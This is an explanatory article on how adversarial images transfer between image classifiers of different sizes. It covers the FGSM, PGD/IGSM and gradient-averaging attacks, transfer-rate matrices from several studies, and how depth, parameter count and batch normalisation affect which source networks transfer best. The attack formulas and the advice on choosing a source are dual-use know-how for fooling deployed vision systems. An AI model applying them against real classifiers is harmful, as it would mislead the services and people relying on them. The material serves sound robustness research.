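# Transfer of adversarial images between smaller and larger image classifiers

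## Adversarial images, transfer, and what "small" and "large" mean

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label. Such images often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool classifier A also fools classifier B, even though the attacker never had access to B. Many real attackers would have no access to the network they want to fool because it runs on someone else's server. They can download a public network and compute on that instead, but it may be much smaller than the target. Researchers have therefore measured whether the sizes of the two networks affect transfer, and in which direction.

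Most of these measurements use classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted by the nouns they depict. In work on classifiers, "ImageNet" usually means a smaller set that was used in an annual competition. That set has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 categories, with one correct label for each image (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). The categories vary in how specific they are, and 120 of them are dog breeds.

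An ImageNet classifier takes in an image and outputs 1,000 probabilities, one for each category. The VGG networks, introduced in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014), are typical. Their input is a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers between 0 and 255. The network's layers transform these numbers by multiplying them with weights, the network's parameters, and a final step (the softmax) turns the resulting 1,000 scores into probabilities. The label is the category with the highest probability, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that label is correct.

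Training adjusts a network's parameters θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is high when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label y of an image x. An attacker instead keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss.

### How an attacker makes an adversarial image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label of their choosing, and got AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, to classify a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. On small images of handwritten digits, adversarial changes reduced a network's accuracy to zero, while random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%.

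The direction of a change thus matters far more than its size, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple reason in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear unit multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Random shifts in the inputs mostly cancel in the sum. But if an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, the effects add up, and the sum moves by ε·m·n, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift in the sum therefore grows with n, which is 150,528 for an ImageNet image, while the shift in each input stays at ε.

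Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work on them, and so arrived at the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss rises as that value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction, so the attack raises or lowers each pixel value by exactly ε. It requires one backward pass through the network. In their demonstration, changing pixel values by a single step on the 0 to 255 scale changed the label that the ImageNet network GoogLeNet gave to a photograph.

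The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value. With ε = 16, a pixel value of 120 can end up anywhere from 104 to 136, and a value of 250 anywhere from 234 to 255, the maximum. Papers that scale pixel values from 0 to 1 write the same budget as 16/255. Many papers call this kind of limit an ℓ∞ bound.

One step is crude, because the gradient changes as the image changes. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeated the step with a small step size α and recomputed the gradient each time:

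xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ), starting from x₀ = x

Clip moves any pixel value outside the budget, or outside the range from 0 to 255, to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 16, the attack took 20 steps of size 1. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used the same loop but started it at a random point within the budget. It identified the loop as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation method, which is why the attack is called PGD. Other papers use I-FGSM or IGSM for a many-step attack of this kind, with or without the random start.

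These attacks can fail even against the network whose gradient the attacker uses. Kurakin and colleagues kept most of their experiments to budgets of 16 or less, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than a hundred transfer attacks, treats ε = 16 with ten steps of 1.6 as common practice.

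Both formulas describe an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. On ImageNet the error can be minor, and Kurakin and colleagues note that the classifier may merely mistake one breed of sled dog for another. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a particular wrong label y* and lowers the loss for it, so y* replaces y in the formula and the plus sign becomes a minus. This is harder, and Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps for it instead of ten.

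The defence that recurs most often in the transfer literature is adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write it as a game between two optimisers:

min over θ of the average, over training images, of [ max over permitted changes δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training uses an attack such as PGD to carry out the inner maximisation on each batch of training images, then updates the classifier to lower its loss on the resulting images. An adversarially trained classifier resists attacks much better than one trained only on clean images.

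### Source, target and the transfer matrix

The source model is the classifier on which the attacker computes the gradient and builds the image. The target model is the different classifier to which the attacker then gives the finished image. Many papers call the source the surrogate and the target the victim. The term "target model" is unrelated to "targeted attack", which means an attack that aims for a particular label. When the source and target are the same network, the attack is called white-box.

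The transfer rate is the percentage of adversarial images made on the source that the target misclassifies, usually measured on photographs that the target classified correctly before the attacker altered them. Some papers instead report the target's accuracy on the adversarial images, so lower numbers mean stronger transfer. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) does this, so an accuracy of 13% in its matrices means a transfer rate of 87%. For targeted attacks, it reports the matching rate, which is the percentage of adversarial images to which the target gives the attacker's chosen label.

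A transfer matrix collects such rates for a group of classifiers. Each row is a source, each column is a target, and the diagonal holds the white-box results. Wang and colleagues report a single row, with ResNet-50 as the source. Images they built with the many-step attack fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, VGG-16 36.5%, Inception-v3 17.7%, and a vision transformer 7.5%. With the one-step attack, the rate on ResNet-50 fell to 49.2%, but the rates on the other three rose to 54.6%, 32.8% and 11.9%. Success against the source is therefore a poor guide to transfer. A natural explanation is that the many-step attack fits the image to quirks of ResNet-50's gradient that other networks do not share.

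A row like this one ranks targets for a single source, ResNet-50. To see whether a bigger network would have been a better or worse source, we have to compare the cells in a column, where the target is fixed and the source varies. A third comparison is between transfer from A to B and transfer from B to A, which are in mirrored cells across the diagonal. Much of the confusion about size comes from mixing up the second and third comparisons.

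### Families, depth, width and parameter count

A family is a group of classifiers built from the same kind of block. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes most of the families that matter for transfer. VGG networks are stacks of layers with small 3-by-3-pixel filters, each layer feeding the next. Inception networks, of which GoogLeNet was the first, run filters of several sizes side by side and join their outputs. ResNets add the input of each block to its output, a shortcut that makes very deep networks trainable. DenseNets pass the output of every layer to all later layers in the same block. MobileNets split each convolution into two operations that together need less computation, so that the network can run on a phone.

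Two other families are EfficientNets and vision transformers. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, used an automated search to design a small network, then enlarged it step by step in fixed proportions. The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) cuts the image into square patches, typically 16 pixels on a side, and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Every layer of a vision transformer can relate any patch to any other, instead of relying mainly on convolutions, which work on small neighbourhoods.

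Size can mean several things within and across these families. Depth is the number of layers. Width is the number of channels in a layer, or in a transformer the length of the vector that represents each patch. The parameter count is the number of weights in the whole network. These measures can disagree badly, as figures from Su and colleagues and, for the two transformers, from Dosovitskiy and colleagues show:

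| Classifier | Layers | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138 |
| Inception-v3 | 48 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 25.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 152 | 60.6 |
| DenseNet-121 | 121 | 8.2 |
| DenseNet-169 | 169 | 14.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | 161 | 29.0 |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 86 |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 632 |

VGG-16 has the fewest layers and by far the most parameters of the convolutional networks in the table. DenseNet-121 has more than seven times as many layers but about a seventeenth of the parameters, so a transfer from VGG-16 to DenseNet-121 goes from small to large by depth but from large to small by parameter count.

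The reason is how the two networks distribute their weights. VGG-16's convolutions produce a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 512 channels, and the next layer connects each of these 25,088 numbers to each of 4,096 units. That layer has about 103 million of the network's 138 million parameters. DenseNet's layers are very narrow by comparison. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks*, explain that each layer needs to add only a few channels, 32 in DenseNet-121, because it has access to everything earlier layers in its block produced.

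Even within one family, a deeper network can have fewer parameters. DenseNet-161 has fewer layers than DenseNet-169 but twice the parameters, because each of its layers adds more channels (48). The number of weights in a convolution grows with the product of its input and output channels, so doubling a network's width roughly quadruples its parameters, while doubling its depth only doubles them. Larger EfficientNets are deeper and wider and also take in larger images, so comparing a small one with a large one doesn't show which of the three changes mattered. Layer counts are also not comparable between families, because one layer of a vision transformer contains an attention step and a small two-layer network.

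The largest classifiers differ from smaller ones in training data as well as size. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first trained their transformers on JFT-300M, Google's collection of 303 million images, then replaced the output layer and continued training on ImageNet. When they used only ImageNet for the first stage, ViT-Large performed worse than the smaller ViT-Base, and the larger models showed their full advantage only with JFT-300M. A foundation-scale classifier is one built on a general-purpose image model trained on tens of millions of images or more. Other such models include CLIP, which OpenAI trained on images with their captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels. If a foundation-scale classifier is hard to fool, the reason could be its parameter count, its training data, or both.

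### Direction gap and fixed-target comparison

Suppose that a study has settled on a measure of size and has a small and a large classifier to compare. Two statements about them sound alike. One is that images made on the large network fool the small one more often than the reverse. The other is that the small network is the better source. They can both be true at once. The following matrix is invented, and gives transfer rates in percent:

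| Source (row) / target (column) | Small | Large | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 98 | 30 | 45 |
| Large | 50 | 97 | 35 |
| Third | 65 | 35 | 99 |

The direction gap is the transfer rate from large to small minus the rate from small to large. Here it is 50 − 30 = 20 points in favour of the large network. A fixed-target comparison uses both networks as sources against the same third model, shown in the last column. There the small network has the higher transfer rate, 45 against 35. So the large network is the worse source against the third model, even though its adversarial images fool the small network more often than the small network's images fool it.

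The last row shows how this is possible. Images made on the third model fool the small network 65% of the time and the large one 35%, so the small network is easier to fool by 30 points. But it is also the better source by 10 points, so the direction gap is 30 − 10 = 20 points.

A rough model makes the bookkeeping general. Suppose that each transfer rate is the sum of three parts:

rate(s → t) = A(s) + V(t) + C(s, t)

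A(s) is the strength of the source and V(t) the vulnerability of the target. C(s, t) is the affinity between the two, which is high when they resemble each other and, by assumption, the same in both directions. Then, for a large network L, a small network S and a third model M:

direction gap = [A(L) − A(S)] + [V(S) − V(L)]

fixed-target difference = [A(L) − A(S)] + [C(L, M) − C(S, M)]

Both quantities include the difference in source strength, which is what most people mean when they ask whether small or large networks make better sources. The direction gap also includes the difference in vulnerability, but the affinity between the two networks cancels out. The fixed-target difference doesn't depend on vulnerability, because the target is the same, but it still depends on each network's affinity with the third model.

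Real transfer rates do not add up exactly, if only because none can exceed 100%, but the additive model can still be tested on one of the earliest transfer matrices. Szegedy and colleagues trained several networks on handwritten digits. Two of them differed mainly in width, with 100 units in each of two hidden layers in one and 200 in the other. Images from the wider network fooled the narrower one 20.3% of the time, and the reverse rate was 6.6%, a direction gap of 13.7 points. With each of the four other networks in turn as the third network, the additive model predicts gaps of 3.5 to 8.9 points, all in the right direction but too small. The wider network was also the better source against all four of the others, sometimes by a fraction of a point, but its images carried about 12% more distortion, which may explain some of its advantage.

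Independent work supports treating the target's vulnerability as a separate factor. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) identifies two strong influences on transfer: the target's own vulnerability and the source's alignment with the target. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found an extreme case with handwritten digits. Images made on an ordinary network fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, while images made on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. The difference is more likely to have arisen because the ordinary network was an easy target than because adversarial training made the other network a much better source.

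Whether small networks are easier targets has to be measured. Mądry and colleagues found that networks with more capacity resisted transferred images better, on handwritten digits and on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* links higher target complexity to greater vulnerability, which seems to contradict that result. But complexity there concerns how steeply the loss responds to changes in the input. Regularisation during training can reduce it in a network of any size, so it is not a proxy for parameter count.

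*Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that transfer is not symmetric. It also reports that adversarial images made on large models transfer less well than those made on small models when both classify well. This second finding compares models only as sources of adversarial images, so it does not imply that images transfer better from small models to large ones than from large to small.

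The fixed-target comparison is usually the useful one for an attacker, who can choose only the source and so would pick the one with the highest number in the target's column. The affinity term complicates this comparison. If the target and the small source are both VGG networks, the small source may transfer better because of its family, and the ranking of the same two sources could reverse against a ResNet. Taking both sources from one family removes much of this problem, though a ResNet-50 may still resemble a given target more than a ResNet-152 does. Averaging over targets from several families also helps, provided that no single family dominates the list.

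## Shallow and deep networks in the first ImageNet comparisons

Liu and colleagues produced the first large matrix of transfer rates between ImageNet classifiers in 2016. They mainly wanted to know whether adversarial images transfer between large networks at all. Their five classifiers were VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers, so the matrix also allows a small comparison of networks by depth.

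### Five networks and 100 images

Liu and colleagues drew 100 validation images that all five networks classified correctly. For each image and each source, they ran an optimiser for 100 rounds to lower −log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the source assigns to the correct label. They did not limit the change to any single pixel value. The learning rate determined how far an image moved, which they reported as a root mean square deviation (RMSD), the square root of the average squared change in a pixel value. The RMSD was about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale. An attack with ε = 16 cannot produce an RMSD above 16, so these changes were large.

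Converted from remaining accuracy, their transfer rates in percent were:

| Source (row) / target (column) | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 100 | 80 | 77 | 79 | 82 |
| ResNet-101 | 79 | 100 | 81 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-152 | 82 | 87 | 100 | 81 | 89 |
| VGG-16 | 83 | 83 | 78 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 66 | 62 | 61 | 81 | 100 |

Adversarial images made on ResNet-152 fooled ResNet-50 82% of the time, while images made on ResNet-50 fooled ResNet-152 77% of the time. Images made on ResNet-152 also fooled ResNet-101 more often than the reverse, by 6 points. Between ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, images made on the smaller network transferred better, by 1 point.

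With 100 images, a gap of 5 points is five images. In the case most favourable to a real difference, the two directions disagreed on only those five. If each disagreement were equally likely to go either way, all five would still fall on the same side one time in sixteen. The evidence for a difference between ResNet-152 and ResNet-50 is a little stronger over several attacks. Liu and colleagues also tried FGSM and a one-step attack that moves the image along the gradient itself instead of its sign, both at about the same distortion. The gap was 9 points with FGSM and 12 with the other attack. All three gaps favour ResNet-152 as the source, but they come from the same 100 images, so they aren't three independent tests.

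Part of the gap may arise because ResNet-50 is easier to disturb in general. As a control, Liu and colleagues added random noise to the same images, without using a source network. At an RMSD of 23.6, ResNet-50 mislabelled 21.7% of the noisy images and ResNet-152 mislabelled 16.9%. This difference of 4.8 points is almost as large as the 5-point gap between the two transfer directions.

That explanation would work if the two networks were equally good sources, but ResNet-152 is also the better source in this matrix. It beats ResNet-50 by 2 points against VGG-16 and by 7 against both GoogLeNet and ResNet-101. The additive model of source strength, target vulnerability and affinity predicts a gap of 5, 7 or 12 points between the two directions of transfer, depending on whether the third network is ResNet-101, VGG-16 or GoogLeNet.

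Outside the ResNets, depth is a poor guide to how well a network's adversarial images transfer. VGG-16 has the fewest layers of the five networks but was one of the best sources. Its images fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images from either of the other ResNets did. GoogLeNet was the weakest source against every ResNet, and it also mislabelled the most noisy images, a third of them. As a result, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet have the largest gap in the matrix between the two directions of transfer, at 28 points.

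Liu and colleagues tried to explain why images transfer by studying the geometry of the networks. For each pair of networks, they computed the cosine of the angle between the two gradients on the same image, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine averaged 0.03 or 0.04 for pairs of ResNets and 0.02 for VGG-16 with any ResNet. These values are small, but two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.003. The networks also often made the same mistakes. When images made on VGG-16 fooled both ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, the two gave the same wrong label 40% of the time, compared with 23% for ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

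For targeted attacks, the matrix doesn't show how network size affects transfer. At most 4% of the images made on one network received the attacker's chosen label from another, and the difference between 1% and 4% is three images.

### Direction gaps in three families

Two years later Lei Wu, Zhanxing Zhu, Cheng Tai and Weinan E ran a much larger comparison in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They took pretrained networks from the PyTorch library and, for each experiment, 5,000 random validation images that every network in it classified correctly. The budget was ε = 15. They used FGSM and IGSM, here with five steps of size 5. The transfer rates for IGSM, in percent, were:

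| Source / target | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | – | 43.4 | 58.0 | 51.7 | 49.2 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 57.2 | – | 41.6 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 43.2 |
| VGG-13 | 26.8 | 10.8 | – | 90.7 | 15.9 | 11.7 |
| VGG-16 | 26.1 | 11.1 | 91.1 | – | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | 63.8 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 57.8 | – | 73.6 |
| DenseNet-161 | 56.3 | 54.6 | 56.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 | – |

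Transfer depends mostly on architecture family. Adversarial images made on either VGG fool the other nine times in ten, but they fool ResNet-101 at most slightly more than one time in ten. Images made on either DenseNet also transfer better to the other DenseNet than to any other model.

Within each family, mirrored cells give the direction gap. Wu and colleagues ran a further experiment with ResNet-34, ResNet-152, VGG-13 and VGG-19, in which IGSM took 100 steps of size 1, and it adds two more pairs:

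| Pair | FGSM, large to small | FGSM, small to large | Gap | IGSM, large to small | IGSM, small to large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and 101 | 48.5 | 36.9 | 11.6 | 57.2 | 43.4 | 13.8 |
| ResNet-34 and 152 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 7.0 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 10.7 |
| DenseNet-121 and 161 | 43.4 | 38.5 | 4.9 | 78.5 | 73.6 | 4.9 |
| VGG-13 and 16 | 61.9 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 91.1 | 90.7 | 0.4 |
| VGG-13 and 19 | 62.2 | 54.2 | 8.0 | 92.0 | 90.6 | 1.4 |

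All ten gaps are positive. With 5,000 images, random variation in which images are chosen shifts a rate near 50% by about 0.7 percentage points, so the ResNet and DenseNet gaps are real for these networks. The VGG gaps under IGSM are within or close to the noise. Those rates are also near their ceiling, which leaves little room for a gap, and the VGG gap is wider under the weaker FGSM attack.

Adversarial images computed on the larger network of a pair fool the smaller one more often than the reverse. This does not by itself show that an attacker should compute the images on the larger network.

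### The same matrix, read down its columns

Adversarial images made with ResNet-18 fool VGG-13 58.0% of the time, compared with 41.6% for images made with ResNet-101. ResNet-18 is also the better source against VGG-16, by 11.7 percentage points, and against DenseNet-121, by 2.3 points. ResNet-101 is better against DenseNet-161, with a success rate of 43.2% compared with 35.8% for ResNet-18.

The DenseNets behave similarly. DenseNet-121 is the better source against ResNet-18 (63.8% to 56.3%) and, by 2 or 3 points, against the two VGGs, while DenseNet-161 is better against ResNet-101 (54.6% to 50.7%). So in both families, the larger network is the better source only against the larger network of the other family. Perhaps deep networks resemble one another across families, but two results are weak evidence for that, and both reverse under FGSM. With that attack, ResNet-18 is better against DenseNet-161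 (30.0% to 28.7%) and DenseNet-121 is better against ResNet-101 (34.4% to 33.8%), while DenseNet-161 is better against the two VGGs by a point or less.

Images made on ResNet-18 fool VGG-13 more often than images made on ResNet-101 do, by 16.4 points. But when images made on each ResNet are tested on the other, those made on ResNet-101 succeed more often, by 13.8 points, because ResNet-18 is much easier to fool. Images made on VGG-13 fool ResNet-18 26.8% of the time and ResNet-101 10.8% of the time, and the gap is at least 13 points for three of the four source networks outside the ResNet family.

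The additive model fits the DenseNet pair fairly well. With each of the four outside networks in turn as the third network, it predicts direction gaps between 1.5 and 7.6 points, compared with a measured gap of 4.9. For the ResNet pair it predicts −0.4, 3.3, 10.8 and 9.1, all below the measured 13.8. This may be partly because percentages don't add neatly. Deep-to-shallow transfer within a family may also have an advantage that source strength and vulnerability don't capture.

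### Do deeper sources transfer worse?

Wu and colleagues concluded that large models are worse sources of transferable adversarial images than small ones when both classify well. They state this sometimes in terms of depth and sometimes in terms of parameter count.

Their main evidence on ImageNet is a scatter plot of source models by error rate on clean images and number of parameters, where each point is labelled with its transfer rate to VGG-19. They left out the other VGGs because their similarity to VGG-19 would have obscured other factors. The sources that transfer well have both low error and few parameters.

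They offer a plausible reason why error rate matters. Accurate networks all approximate the true boundaries between categories, so they resemble one another, while a poor network has boundaries of its own. A small example on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation. LeNet, a simple early convolutional network, had a test accuracy of 76.9%, against 92.4% for a 20-layer ResNet and 94.2% for a DenseNet. Images made on LeNet fooled the two better networks only about 29% of the time, whereas images made on either of those two fooled the other about 72% of the time, so small size alone doesn't make a network a good source.

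For size they had no reason to offer and said so. They therefore ran two more experiments, both with FGSM only. In the first they trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, with 0, 2, 4 or 8 hidden layers of 500 units, and attacked them with ε = 40. The transfer rates, in percent, were:

| Source / target | 0 layers | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 layers | – | 62.9 | 62.9 | 64.4 |
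| 2 layers | 52.9 | – | 48.3 | 49.4 |
| 4 layers | 47.3 | 43.1 | – | 44.8 |
| 8 layers | 31.2 | 29.2 | 29.0 | – |

The shallower source scores higher in every column. Unusually, the scores barely change along a row, with the eight-layer source scoring between 29.0% and 31.2% on every target. Because the targets are about equally easy to fool, the direction gap reflects almost only source strength. The gap between eight layers and none is 31.2 − 64.4 = −33.2 points. All six pairs have negative gaps, the opposite of what the ImageNet pairs show.

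The table has two weaknesses. Wu and colleagues say that all their digit networks exceeded 98% accuracy on test images, but a network with no hidden layers is a linear classifier. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, trained a model with a single linear layer on the same digits and got 92.4%. Either the zero-layer network was less accurate than stated or it was not linear. Dropping it leaves the order among two, four and eight layers unchanged. More importantly, the table omits the diagonal, so it doesn't show how often FGSM fooled the source network itself. If FGSM's single step often fails on an eight-layer network, that network's images will transfer badly for a reason that has little to do with depth.

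The CIFAR-10 experiment, with ε = 10, is messier:

| Source / target | ResNet-20 | ResNet-44 | ResNet-56 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | – | 70.4 | 64.0 | 71.6 |
| ResNet-44 | 65.4 | – | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-56 | 66.2 | 62.9 | – | 40.3 |

Shallower ResNets produce adversarial images that transfer better to the DenseNet, and ResNet-56 does much worse than the other two. Against ResNet-20, however, ResNet-56 does slightly better than ResNet-44, a counter-example that Wu and colleagues acknowledged. The difference in success rate between the two directions of transfer also changes sign across pairs. It is −5.0 points for ResNet-44 and ResNet-20, +2.2 for ResNet-56 and ResNet-20, and +5.8 for ResNet-56 and ResNet-44. ResNet-56's 40.3% success rate against the DenseNet is odd, since it fools the other two ResNets well over 60% of the time. Because only one network was trained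 at each depth, the comparison can't show whether this low rate reflects depth or an unlucky training run.

Their own ImageNet results contain a clearer exception, which they don't discuss. VGG-19 is a better source than VGG-13 against DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and ResNet-34, by 2.4 to 3.0 points under IGSM and by 2.7 to 5.1 under FGSM. The two VGGs differ by six layers but only slightly in parameter count, so this is close to a pure comparison of depth.

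Going from ResNet-18 to ResNet-101 changes the type of block as well as the depth. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 use blocks of two convolutions, while ResNet-50 and deeper versions use blocks of three, with a narrow middle. Liu and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-152, which share a block type, and found that the deeper network was the better source. The change of block, the difference in distortion and Liu and colleagues' sample of 100 images could each explain part of the disagreement between the two studies. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) found ResNet-18, 34 and 50 about equal as sources against commercial object classifiers, so later evidence doesn't settle the matter in favour of shallow sources either.

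### Averaging the gradient

Wu and colleagues suspected that a source network's gradient is partly noise. The losses of accurate networks rise and fall in much the same places at a large scale, but each loss surface is rough up close, and the gradient at a single point reflects that roughness. An attack that follows this gradient fits the image to local bumps that other networks don't have.

Their remedy is to average the gradient over a small neighbourhood. At each step the attacker makes m copies of the current image, adds different random noise to each, and averages the m gradients:

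Gₜ = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇ₓL(θ, xₜ + ξᵢ, y), where each ξᵢ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

xₜ₊₁ = Clip( xₜ + α · sign(Gₜ) )

The bumps differ from copy to copy and mostly cancel, leaving the broad slope. Wu and colleagues used m = 20 copies and σ = 15. Five steps take 100 gradient computations per image, so they compared the method with an ordinary IGSM attack of 100 steps.

They checked the idea in two ways before using it. The source's averaged gradient had a higher cosine similarity to the target's ordinary gradient than the source's ordinary gradient did, and this similarity rose as m grew. They also split ResNet-34's gradient on one photograph into its averaged direction and the remainder perpendicular to it. A small change in either direction fooled ResNet-34. A small change along the averaged direction also fooled DenseNet-121, but even a large change along the perpendicular direction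 didn't alter its label.

Averaging raised transfer enormously. From ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121 the rate went from 52.5% to 81.3%, and from VGG-19 to ResNet-152 it went from 16.7% to 41.6%. On the question of size, the interesting thing is what it did to the advantage of the small source. The table gives the transfer rate from ResNet-34 minus the rate from ResNet-152, in points, so a positive number means that the small source did better:

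| Attack | Against DenseNet-121 | Against VGG-13 | Against VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.1 | 11.1 | 9.9 |
| FGSM with averaging | 3.9 | 8.1 | 7.3 |
| IGSM, 100 steps | −1.0 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| IGSM, 5 steps with averaging | −4.9 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

ResNet-34 does worse relative to ResNet-152 in every column as the attack improves. Against VGG-19, its lead fell from 6.2 points (49.1% versus 42.9%) under plain IGSM to 1.9 points (74.5% versus 72.6%) with averaging. The odds of success, which don't squeeze together near the top, also converged, from a ratio of 1.28 in ResNet-34's favour to 1.10, so the narrowing is not just an effect of both rates approaching 100%. Against DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 was already slightly ahead, and its lead grew.

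One plausible explanation is that deeper networks have rougher gradients, so averaging helps them more. Part of the apparent weakness of deep sources would then come from the attack. Wu and colleagues don't make this argument, and their data are only weak evidence for it. The best noise level also depended on the source, at about 15 for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161, so a fixed σ of 15 may have understated how well adversarial images from some deep sources transfer.

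If averaging strengthens the deep source most, it should widen the direction gap. For ResNet-34 and ResNet-152, the gap widens from 10.7 to 12.5 points under IGSM but narrows from 7.0 to 4.9 under FGSM, so the prediction holds only for IGSM.

The VGG sources gained too, VGG-19 more than VGG-13. Its lead over VGG-13 against ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-34 grew from 2.4–3.0 points to 6.6–8.3 points. Averaging can remove noise from a gradient but can't add features that the network never learned, and it didn't help LeNet as a source on CIFAR-10, where LeNet's rate against ResNet-20 under FGSM went from 29.0% to 28.7%.

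### What changed in the 2020 version

Two of the four researchers published a revised version at a machine learning conference two years later, titled *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu and Zhu, 2020). The transfer rates in its tables are the same, but the "variance-reduced attack" is now called the "smoothed gradient attack". The revision also corrects the IGSM rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 in the text to 15.9%. The 2018 version had given 19.1%, which is the FGSM rate.

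The one substantial addition is a second target, ResNet-152, for the scatter plot of sources by error and parameter count. The strong sources again have low error and few parameters, and the IGSM rates range from 7.6% to 51.4%. This time Wu and Zhu left out the ResNets to avoid family resemblance, so the remaining sources were DenseNets, VGGs, AlexNet and SqueezeNet, a network designed to have very few parameters. The VGGs have by far the most parameters of these. The poor results for parameter-heavy sources therefore come mostly from the VGGs, which the matrix of six networks had already shown to do badly against ResNet-152.

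Wu and Zhu stated the claim more firmly than the 2018 version, which had noted that the CIFAR-10 table contains counter-examples. They kept the table but dropped that remark, and called the results "basically consistent" with the finding that deeper sources transfer less well. They still wrote that they had not fully understood why.

### Why VGG-16 looks strong in one study and weak in the other

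Liu and colleagues found VGG-16 to be one of the best sources, and Su and colleagues also found VGG networks to be strong sources. In Wu and colleagues' matrix, however, VGG-16 is close to useless as a source outside its own family. One likely reason for the disagreement is that Wu and colleagues used the PyTorch versions with batch normalisation, which the original VGG-16 lacks.

Batch normalisation makes deep networks easier to train by rescaling their internal values using the mean and spread over the current batch of images. Benz, Zhang and Kweon (2020), in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability*, found that adversarial images transfer better when they are made on a network without it. They argue that normalisation pushes a network to rely on patterns that predict the label but are easily destroyed by tiny changes, and that attacks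 on sturdier patterns carry over better to other networks. VGG-16 was slightly more accurate on clean images with normalisation than without it (73.4% to 71.6%), but less accurate under a weak PGD attack (6.0% to 15.6%).

Galloway and colleagues measured how normalisation affects transfer. They made adversarial images on VGG-11 with and without normalisation and tested them on VGG-13, 16 and 19. On targets without normalisation, images from the unnormalised source lowered accuracy by 16.5 to 20.4 points more than images from the normalised source did. On targets with normalisation, the gap was only 2.1 to 4.9 points. Modern ResNets and DenseNets are normalised, so this effect alone probably cannot explain why a source fools ResNet-101 only 11% of the time.

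In the same experiment, deeper targets were more accurate on adversarial images made with the plain VGG-11. The plain VGG-13 kept 37.8% accuracy, VGG-16 43.8% and VGG-19 47.9%, and these gaps were far larger than the deeper networks' small lead on clean images. However, Galloway and colleagues used only one source, a shallow VGG, so the deeper targets may also have done better because they resemble it less.

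### Old networks and weak attacks

The ImageNet networks in these comparisons are all convolutional and date from 2016 or earlier. The attacks were weak even for their time, since momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into the next one, already existed in 2018. In Wu and colleagues' tests from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121, the five-step IGSM attack succeeded 15.9% of the time. Adding momentum raised this to 28.4%, adding gradient averaging instead raised it to 44.7%, and adding both raised it to 60.9%. A conclusion about which sources are weak could easily depend on which of these attacks was used.

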